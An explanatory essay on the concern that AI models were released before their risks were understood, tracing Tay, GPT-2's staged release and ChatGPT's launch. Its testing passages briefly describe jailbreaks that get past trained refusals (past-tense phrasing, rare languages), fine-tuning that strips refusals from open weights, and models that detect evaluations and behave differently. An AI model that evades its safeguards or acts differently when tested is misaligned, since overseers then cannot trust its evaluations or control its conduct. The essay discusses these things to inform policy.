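# The public concern that AI was released before its risks were understood

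## What the complaint says, and what releasing an AI model involves

The complaint that companies released artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone understood its risks became common after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Citizens, scientists, politicians and people who work at AI companies all make this complaint. It is mostly about large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it, whether to a few partners or to everyone.

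The research arm of the United Nations has published a typical version. United Nations University, in *The Great AI Release*, called the public rollout "one of the largest uncontrolled social experiments in human history", one that began before schools, lawmakers or exposed workers had time to prepare. The university would have put scientific uses first and opened the tools to the public in phases. (It also concedes that nobody could have kept them in the laboratory for long, with companies competing and capable models circulating freely.)

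Complaints of this kind combine at least four claims: the makers did not understand the system, they gave too many people access to it, nobody outside the company could stop them, and the public never agreed to take part.

Any of these can be true without the others. A company that barely understands its model may show it only to fifty outside researchers. Another may know that its model writes convincing scam emails and still sell it to anyone. A regulator with full power to block a release may review it and approve it. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug consent to take something whose effects nobody knows, while people may have no say over a product that turns out to be harmless. The remedies differ too. More testing can reduce ignorance, but it doesn't obtain anyone's consent, and a regulator that can block a release may understand the model even less than its makers do.

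The claim that AI was released before its risks were understood can mean that nobody could explain how the model arrived at its answers, which is true of large language models generally. It can also mean that nobody knew what would happen once people used the model. How true this is varies a great deal from case to case.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and can in principle point to the line that makes it do something. Developers instead train a language model, starting with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. According to the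 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns grammar, facts, programming and styles of argument because they help it predict text, and it also learns much else that nobody chose.

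A second stage turns the result into a product. People rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals do not always carry over to new situations. For example, the model may answer a dangerous request written in a language that was rare in the training text.

Nobody ever writes down what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers can inspect its weights, which are billions of numbers, but each ability is spread across many of them. Bengio and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably trace an answer back to its cause, and that the methods for trying rest on large simplifications. Developers therefore can't read a model's abilities from its weights the way an engineer can learn a good deal about the strength of a familiar bridge design from the drawings. They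 learn what the model can do by using it, for example by giving it exams and asking it for things it should refuse.

### Degrees of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the options for releasing a model as a scale. It runs from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models that anyone can download along with the training data and code. How much the developer can take back depends on where the release falls on that scale.

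| Degree | Who can use the model, and how | What the developer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use (strictly, no release at all) | Staff only; outsiders may not know the model exists | Everything |
| Restricted access | Approved organisations, usually through the developer's computers | Any organisation's access, unless it holds a copy |
| Public chatbot | Anyone, through a website or app | The model, for all users at once, or single accounts |
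| Programming interface | Other companies, whose software sends requests to the model | The same, though those companies' products may stop working |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines, with freedom to alter the model | The official download, but no copy already made |
| Fully open | As above, with the training data and code as well | As above; the recipe is out too |

Solaiman also counts staged release as a level, in which the developer first releases weaker versions, or admits small groups, and widens access as evidence comes in. Staged release makes more sense as a way of moving between levels than as a level itself, and the developer does not always control when that happens. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a service on its own computers and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

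A model is much harder to withdraw once its weights are openly released. Websites that host the files can delete them, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again, and a modest amount of further training can remove the model's refusals. The owner of a hosted chatbot can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas a developer who has published the weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. Even when an owner switches off a hosted model, the text it has produced remains, as do any smaller models that others have trained on its answers.

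"Too much access" can mean that too many people can use a model or that each person has too much control over it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes publishing a model from people's practical ability to use it, which also takes computing power and skill. A very large open-weight model may have few serious users, while a free chatbot with private weights has hundreds of millions. The chatbot can do more harm in a week, even though only the open-weight model is impossible to recall. Solaiman also stresses that narrow access concentrates power in the developer and keeps out independent researchers who might find what the developer missed. Someone who complains both that access was too wide and that outsiders knew too little is therefore making demands that are hard to meet together.

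### What testing finds before release, and what it misses

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it with fixed sets of questions, check it for particular dangerous skills such as helping with cyberattacks, and "red-team" it, which means people play the attacker and try to make it misbehave. After such tests in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals, that limit what a model will do. Each company decided for itself how to respond. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to validate such decisions before release.

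Testing can miss rare failures because it covers far fewer conversations than users have with a model after release. Suppose a model does something terrible in one conversation out of a million. A company that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, and would need to test roughly three million for a 95 per cent chance. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading systems each week at 700 million or more. If each of them had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 700 times a week.

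Another limit is that tests last only minutes or days, while a habit of relying on a chatbot for company may take months to form. Tests can also miss harms that appear sooner, because they measure something else. In one experiment in the same review, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

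Some users also try to make the model misbehave. Testers can only try what they think of, and the tricks that work are often silly. For example, researchers have got past trained refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A newer problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good result may partly be due to the test itself. A clean result from a red team is still worth knowing, but it shows only that those testers found nothing with the time and access they had, not that the model is safe.

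### Two older ideas behind the complaint

Other technologies have had this problem. It is called Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who described it in 1980. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive because people have built so much around the technology.

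His remedy gets less attention than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, show that he put little faith in better prediction. He wanted decisions that are cheap to correct: small steps, several options kept alive, low sunk costs, a short delay between making a mistake and noticing it. He also thought competition got in the way, since rivals end up perfecting one design and stop looking at others. (In AI the more usual worry is "race dynamics", the pressure to cut safety work because whoever delays may lose.)

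Both sides of the AI argument can use this. Developers can argue that effects only show in use, so they should release early versions and learn from them, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Critics can reply that each step should then be small and reversible. These positions are compatible, and much of the disagreement is about how large each step should be. A hosted chatbot is technically easy to change or switch off, but doing so becomes hard once businesses, schools and software depend on it. On who should decide, Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for never saying who counts as affected by a technology or how those people would gain any influence over it.

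In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of it in operation to judge its risks and benefits. He argues that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, whatever its makers call it, and quotes a European expert group's worry about citizens "enrolled without negotiation as experimental subjects". He draws on the ethics of medical experiments but rejects a requirement for individual informed consent, because nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect, each of those people would hold a veto, and the information they would need does not exist yet.

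In its place he gives sixteen conditions. Seven limit harm by requiring experimenters to exhaust other ways of learning first, monitor what happens while respecting privacy, be able and willing to change course or stop, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and avoid undermining society's resilience. Two more require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities. Four serve the purpose of consent: the people affected know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body has approved it, they can influence how it runs, and they can withdraw. The last three require that vulnerable people are protected, that hazards and benefits are shared fairly, and that any harm is reversed or, failing that, compensated.

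This lets us check the charge that "the public never agreed" by asking whether a legitimate body approved the release and whether people could change its course or withdraw from it. Withdrawing is hard because people who don't use a chatbot can still receive scam emails that someone else writes with it. Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that weightier reasons can override, so a release that fails several of them is not automatically wrong. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, turns the conditions into procedures for schools: small controlled trials before field experiments, a deliberate search for side effects, and stricter requirements once the software works without a teacher's oversight. An ethics committee could run these procedures for an AI maths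 tutor, but it is much less clear who would run them for a general-purpose chatbot.

AI is usually compared with medicines and aircraft. Before selling a new medicine, a drug company must test it on progressively larger groups of consenting volunteers and satisfy a regulator. Doctors continue to report side effects afterwards because some are too rare for any trial to reveal. An aircraft maker must show that catastrophic failures are extremely improbable, which conventionally means around one in a billion flight hours. AI developers can't offer a comparable figure because, according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, since a medicine has a stated use against which to weigh its side effects and a general-purpose model does not. But the requirement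 that someone other than the maker approve the product carries over well enough.

### Tay, and five questions to ask of a release

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled Tay, an experimental chatbot that posted on Twitter. Users soon got it to produce racist and otherwise offensive messages. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that by Friday the company had taken Tay offline and its head of research, Peter Lee, had said Microsoft was "deeply sorry". This small case is convenient for trying out the questions that matter in larger ones.

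1. What was known at release? Too little about what hostile users would do. The BBC's Dave Lee, in *Tay*, quotes the company taking "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".
2. What set the date? This is hard to say. Tay was a research project, which suggests that no customers were waiting for it. Microsoft's annual developer conference, with AI high on the programme, was a week away, and that may or may not have mattered.
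3. What followed? A burst of offensive posts, and a public apology within two days.
4. Could the release be undone? Largely, because Microsoft could switch Tay off, though not erase other people's copies of what it had posted. Staying off proved harder: on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company accidentally put the bot back on Twitter while testing it, and it began posting about drugs.
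5. What would waiting have gained? Probably not much, if Microsoft had spent the time on more of the same tests. A few weeks with a small group of people trying hard to corrupt the bot might well have exposed the weakness. Peter Lee's own conclusion was that Microsoft should go on releasing such bots and improve them "step by step", preferably "without offending people in the process".

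## OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages, but declined to publish it. Given the opening of a text, GPT-2 could continue in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half its attempts were reasonable.

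OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed what the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, less than a tenth the size of the full model, but withheld the other weights, the training code and the dataset, all of which AI researchers normally shared. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

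OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but waited because it didn't know what people would do with it. The usual complaint is that developers release AI despite such uncertainty.

Competition still affected the timing. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI who remembered people saying "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the American elections of November 2018. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related design that called long, realistic articles an exciting application. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon discuss the same ability, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

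### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI had no timetable for release but promised to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it announced a policy of staged release. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, which are mostly the weights.

| 2019 | Version published | What the next interval was for |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Watching how people used a weak version, and finding research partners |
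| May | 355 million | Letting outsiders build detectors from sample texts by all four versions, while partners studied the two largest in private |
| August | 774 million | Collecting the partners' results on the full model, and seeing whether anyone misused the half-size one |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | |

OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters, and older accounts still use those figures. OpenAI could not recall weights once it had published them, so it could only slow the release by waiting before each stage.

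The partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, summarises the contract. Partners had to submit each manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could veto publication, but only on safety grounds. Much of the outside evidence therefore came from researchers whom OpenAI had chosen and whose papers it could block.

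### What the nine months produced

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. The three larger versions of the model wrote stories from the first sentence of a real article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined ratings, out of 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Some readers suspected fake news, and one complained that the story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none suggested that the author wasn't human.

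OpenAI decided it could publish the full model partly because it differed little from the version released in August. That is a fair reason, but a developer that compares each new model only with the last one can take any number of small steps without deciding whether their combined effect is acceptable.

To study what extremists could do with GPT-2, the Middlebury team trained copies of it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, then had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary and mostly kept to the ideology, although the white supremacist one attacked Christianity for a few lines. The experiment showed that extremists could make synthetic propaganda with the model, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so or whether anyone would be persuaded.

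OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. A detector with that accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when few posts are machine-written. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Short texts were harder to judge, and when the Middlebury team tested another laboratory's detector on text from the team's retrained copies, it missed most of it. But that detector hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, so a few flagged posts from a single network of accounts would still be grounds for suspicion.

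OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, which OpenAI attributed to the press coverage, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could miss sophisticated criminals and governments, which don't plan operations on public forums. They add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring also mostly covered people using the smaller models, because OpenAI did not publish the full one until November. The finding was therefore decent evidence of how amateurs used them, but very little evidence of how professionals would use the full model.

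### The dispute over withholding

Many researchers thought the announcement was a stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS", as quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). OpenAI had added to the suspicion by briefing journalists in advance and letting a few of them try the full model, which academics couldn't use. One headline told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. The Next Web blamed both OpenAI, for mixing news about one model with a general discussion of release ethics, and headline writers, for turning "we aren't sure it's safe" into "too dangerous to release".

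The suspicion is hard to settle, because a laboratory that warns its model does something new and risky also advertises that it has done something new. Shevlane points out that researchers tend to hear such a warning as a claim for credit. A machine learning researcher whose post appears on Zeus News thought the concern might well be sincere, but also that OpenAI had a habit of courting the press. He expected any of dozens of laboratories to produce something similar within a month or two, which would make withholding the model pointless.

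The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, was more worried about the effect on science. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their work private, and EFF feared that OpenAI had given them a respectable excuse by withholding the model on the basis of a bullet-point list of risks. It wanted OpenAI to give the full model to academics, at least. The group also criticized OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from computer security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a fix before publishing. The public's readiness to believe fake news can't be fixed like a software flaw, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model.

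I think EFF was right that the analogy fails, but its failure also counts against immediate openness. Publishing a software flaw does some good because someone can then fix it. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that openness probably benefits security less in AI than in computer security.

The best argument for releasing the model was that it would help people build defences against abuse. Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind the model, thought a foreign government was the most likely serious abuser. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) put the cost of copying the model at $50,000 to $100,000, which a government could easily afford but the people who might build defences often could not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" after weighing this against the couple of months that withholding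 the model would give everyone to prepare.

OpenAI's later work on detectors weakened this argument somewhat. Its detector, built on a different type of model, outperformed detectors of the same size built on GPT-2. It needed plenty of text from the largest GPT-2, since detectors trained on text from smaller versions did worse against the larger ones. A developer can publish sample texts while withholding the weights, as OpenAI did in May. Outsiders who wanted to retrain the model, as the Middlebury team did, still needed the weights.

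OpenAI's main reply was that the field needed practice. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said that researchers would one day need "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was making one because none existed in AI. Shevlane's interviewees also admitted that the decision was partly symbolic. By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its staged release so that the field would have a complete test case. This is a respectable reason for the experiment, but it would have applied even if GPT-2 had been harmless.

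### Students copy the model

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, used free computing time from Google to train his own 1.5-billion-parameter model. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July and invited people to talk him out of it. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an hour with OpenAI's staff left him unconvinced, but he decided not to publish after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Leahy still thought GPT-2 was fairly harmless, but he now believed that somebody would eventually build something dangerous, and that researchers should be used to respecting each other's safety concerns by then.

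He gave up less by withholding his model than it had seemed. In an *Addendum*, he reported that his model scored 109 on one standard test and OpenAI's scored about 9, where lower is better. He doubted that his model wrote well enough to be even as dangerous as the version OpenAI had already published.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 by August 2019, with no previous experience of language models. They adapted the published code of a similar model, Grover, and collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had described doing. The computing was worth about $50,000, and Google donated it. *OpenGPT-2*, the paper they wrote with colleagues, reports results close to the original's on most of their tests. They published the weights, arguing that so many others could replicate GPT-2 that defenders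 might as well have the model too. The public therefore had a comparable model about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and OpenAI's last three months of waiting gave very little protection. The students' dataset was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

A company that withholds a model on its own can delay the model's spread only until another group builds and releases a similar one. More than five groups told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Most voluntarily kept their copies to themselves, but one exception was enough to end the delay. Copying a model also gets cheaper over time. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could train the smallest version from scratch for about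 $20. A frontier model costs far more to copy than GPT-2 did, so withholding one can delay its spread for longer.

### Was it a false alarm?

People who doubt a company's warning about a new model often bring up GPT-2. They argue that OpenAI said it was too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened.

This verdict on GPT-2 is mostly fair. OpenAI had said only that the model might be dangerous, and such a warning can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. But OpenAI did revise its view downwards. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled users was "not as immediate as we previously thought". No flood of GPT-2 propaganda came to public notice after November. The model rambled and contradicted itself, so a propagandist would have had to throw away much of what it wrote.

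OpenAI also predicted that the text generators that came after GPT-2 would be more coherent and easier to use, and that misuse would grow as they improved. Solaiman and colleagues thought the serious threat would be a simple public service for producing text in bulk, though they couldn't say when it would arrive. The harmlessness of GPT-2 is no evidence against this prediction, which was about more capable models.

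Later evidence so far supports it, at least on quantity. In 2025 the email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI was writing about half of all the spam it detected. Such estimates rely on AI detectors, which have the weaknesses described above. The same year *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examined a website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI to write its articles. The site then published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Together the studies show spammers and propagandists routinely using language models, which OpenAI had looked for in 2019 and not found. Neither study shows that AI has made spam or propaganda more convincing, or that it has swung an election.

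## ChatGPT goes public, November 2022

On 30 November 2022, three years after GPT-2, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the kind of simple public text service it had warned about. It was free to anyone who opened an account.

Little of the technology was new. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a descendant of a 2020 model, and developers had been using the same basic models through OpenAI's programming interface for almost a year. OpenAI had added a chat window and some training on conversations. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that ChatGPT scored much the same as its predecessors on standard tests but was easier to use.

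### Why November

OpenAI had spent 2022 preparing a much stronger model, GPT-4, and meant to release it early in 2023 along with a few chatbots. It also had a prototype chatbot built on an older model. According to a Forbes report that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman and his colleagues shelved this prototype in the autumn in favour of more specialised tools, which failed to catch on inside the company. In mid-November an executive told staff to release the chatbot in two weeks after all.

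A New York Times report from early 2023, republished by Khaleej Times, gives two reasons for ChatGPT's release, citing people with knowledge of OpenAI. Some executives worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they thought public use of an older model would produce feedback for improving GPT-4. The report names no rival, but the worry had some basis because Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, already had an early version of its chatbot, Claude.

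The people who built ChatGPT emphasize rivals less in their account of the release. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), two of them recall colleagues who wanted to wait for something more polished. There was also a case for waiting for GPT-4. Schulman made the final decision, and he and Altman both believed in getting AI into people's hands quickly. Both accounts could be true, since a company can believe in early release and also fear coming second, but the people who spoke on the record had an obvious reason to prefer the nobler motive.

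### What OpenAI had tested

The team prepared for this release as it had for earlier ones. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 was already in use and "we know that it's already safe enough". Staff and outside groups tried to make ChatGPT misbehave, and trusted users tested it early. The Verge describes a trial with about 50 friends and family members, roughly a tenth of whom used the chatbot every day. Nobody had tested the system for security weaknesses when the two-week sprint began, so the team spent much of the sprint red-teaming.

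The testers got unwanted answers from ChatGPT, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave. The biggest worry was that the model made things up. ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than earlier models in what Schulman called "our limited evaluations", and OpenAI considered that sufficient.

This reasoning has a gap, because GPT-3.5's good record came mostly from use by software developers and is weak evidence about other users. Developers tend to know that a language model makes things up, and they usually put their own product between the model and the public. With ChatGPT, OpenAI mainly changed who used the model, offering much the same one to schoolchildren, patients and people with nobody else to talk to.

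OpenAI called the product a "research preview". Agarwal meant by this an early look at something more polished and a way to find its flaws through public feedback. The label was sincere in that nobody at the company expected a hit, and OpenAI warned in its launch post that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". But the label did not limit who could sign up, and it lowered the standard for acceptable risk. Agarwal said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

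### What the board knew

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University AI policy expert who sat on the board, said in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she repeated this in testimony heard in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling them. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Toner had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

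Neither woman is a neutral witness, since Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and Musk's lawyers called Zilis to testify. "The board" must mean the outside directors, because Altman was a member. Still, their accounts agree on the main point.

People inside OpenAI saw the launch as putting a chat window on an old model, which a chief executive arguably doesn't need board approval to do. That is probably why nobody asked the board. As a result, the only people with formal power over Altman never considered whether to release ChatGPT.

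### How many people came

In an internal poll, most staff guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. According to The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. The Atlantic also reports that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch.

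OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. Several of the figures in between come from *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), an anniversary article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 that collects OpenAI's disclosures.

| Time | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First five days | 1 million | The Verge |
| After two months | More than 30 million | Khaleej Times, from two people who knew the figures |
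| After two months | 100 million | 极客公园 |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | 极客公园 |
| December 2024 | 300 million a week | The Verge |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week | 极客公园 |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI |

The two user figures for the first two months don't match. The larger one is hard to reconcile with 100 million weekly users ten months later, unless it is based on a looser definition of a user. Even the smaller one is 600 times the top of the range that most staff had guessed.

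### Galactica and LaMDA

Earlier in November, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Galactica produced false research, and Meta took it offline after three days. ChatGPT also invented facts but stayed online, probably partly because OpenAI had promised less. Fabricated references are a much more serious failure in a tool for scientists than in a chatbot described as an early demo. Agarwal made a similar point about search engines, where one false statement became a major issue for Google and Microsoft. Galactica, like Tay, was also easy to withdraw because nobody depended on it yet.

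Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but let outsiders try it only in narrow demonstrations. Most people who had heard of LaMDA knew it through Blake Lemoine, a Google researcher who decided it was sentient. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* suggested at the time that OpenAI may have learned from that episode. Google's caution kept LaMDA's mistakes away from the public, but after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and hurried its own AI products along, including the chatbot Bard.

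### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's launch post called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". The full argument, as the company and its staff have made it over the years, goes roughly like this:

1. Laboratory tests can't predict what people will do with a model.
2. The failures of a weak model are small, and developers can use them to make the next one safer.
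3. Schools, lawmakers and everyone else need time to adapt, and they start only when there is something to adapt to.
4. If developers wait, people will eventually meet a much stronger system all at once, which would be worse.

In February 2023 Altman defended showing people tools "early, while still somewhat broken", so that society could give its input and developers could make repeated attempts to get them right. The same year OpenAI, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, named conditions under which it would "significantly change" its plans, among them that releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at any mental task.)

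By 2025 the company had developed a theory to support the policy. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and so treated weak systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expects a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the benefits OpenAI claims for the policy: a better understanding of safety and misuse, time for society to adapt, and useful AI in people's hands.

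Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to The Decoder, he argued that the model's gradual release in 2019 was already iterative deployment. The record supports him. On that reading, ChatGPT departed from this approach because OpenAI offered it to everyone on the first day.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that OpenAI's plan for surviving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, rests on unproven assumptions that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving. One important assumption is continuity, the idea that AI abilities will grow gradually rather than in sudden jumps. If a later system can do something dangerous that earlier ones could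 not do at all, OpenAI may learn little about that danger from the earlier ones.

### Does early release teach what tests cannot?

Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and said that better choices of training data could have reduced the problem. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what their users want, thought it was very hard to anticipate a system's real safety problems before people use it.

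OpenAI's team already knew about most of the ChatGPT faults that made news. Users soon found "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse, but Agarwal said these were not something OpenAI had "completely missed". The team also knew that the model was biased and made things up. It was surprised by how many people used ChatGPT and by what they cared about.

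Developers can learn from public use while limiting the number of users. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000. Fifty testers who each hold ten conversations a day for two weeks have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If 50,000 people each hold one conversation a day for a week, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them sees it. With 30 million people, the failure happens about 2,100 times in that week. A launch of the size that OpenAI's staff expected would therefore have revealed most such faults with a tiny fraction of the harm. OpenAI could have kept it to that size with a waiting list, as Microsoft did with its Bing chatbot a few months later. Some effects, such as what happens to homework when every pupil has a chatbot, appear only at scale, but they are also the hardest to reverse.

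The newest version of OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment fits this better than the launch of ChatGPT does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that this reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss, but none of that use was public.

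### Were the lessons applied in time?

Within weeks of the release, OpenAI was updating ChatGPT in response to complaints, for example about long-winded answers. The company added successful jailbreaks to its training data and used one chatbot to attack another to produce more. Leike expected this to make jailbreaking much harder, though perhaps never impossible.

The larger lessons from ChatGPT came too late for GPT-4, which had already gone through months of testing and was nearly ready when ChatGPT launched. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, leaving less than four months to learn from millions of users and change anything. Some faults were also hard to fix. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, its head of product, Nick Turley, told The Verge that the chatbot's fabrications were still a problem, and that most people, unlike the early enthusiasts, should not have to double-check its answers.

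To learn from a release, a company also needs people monitoring it. If The Atlantic's account is right, some of OpenAI's safety staff didn't know that ChatGPT had been released.

### Who pays for the failures?

Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, collected researchers' objections that winter. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared early release to putting a chemical in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer, and said, "After, you can't take it back". Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions soon after they first encounter a subject, so a confident falsehood at that point may stick even if the developer corrects the model a week later. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought the release was premature and drew a comparison with the standards for new drugs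 and vehicles.

The water comparison is too harsh in one way, since people choose to open a chatbot and many find it useful. It fits better for people who had no choice, such as teachers who had to rethink their assignments in the middle of a school year. New York City's schools were among those that banned ChatGPT.

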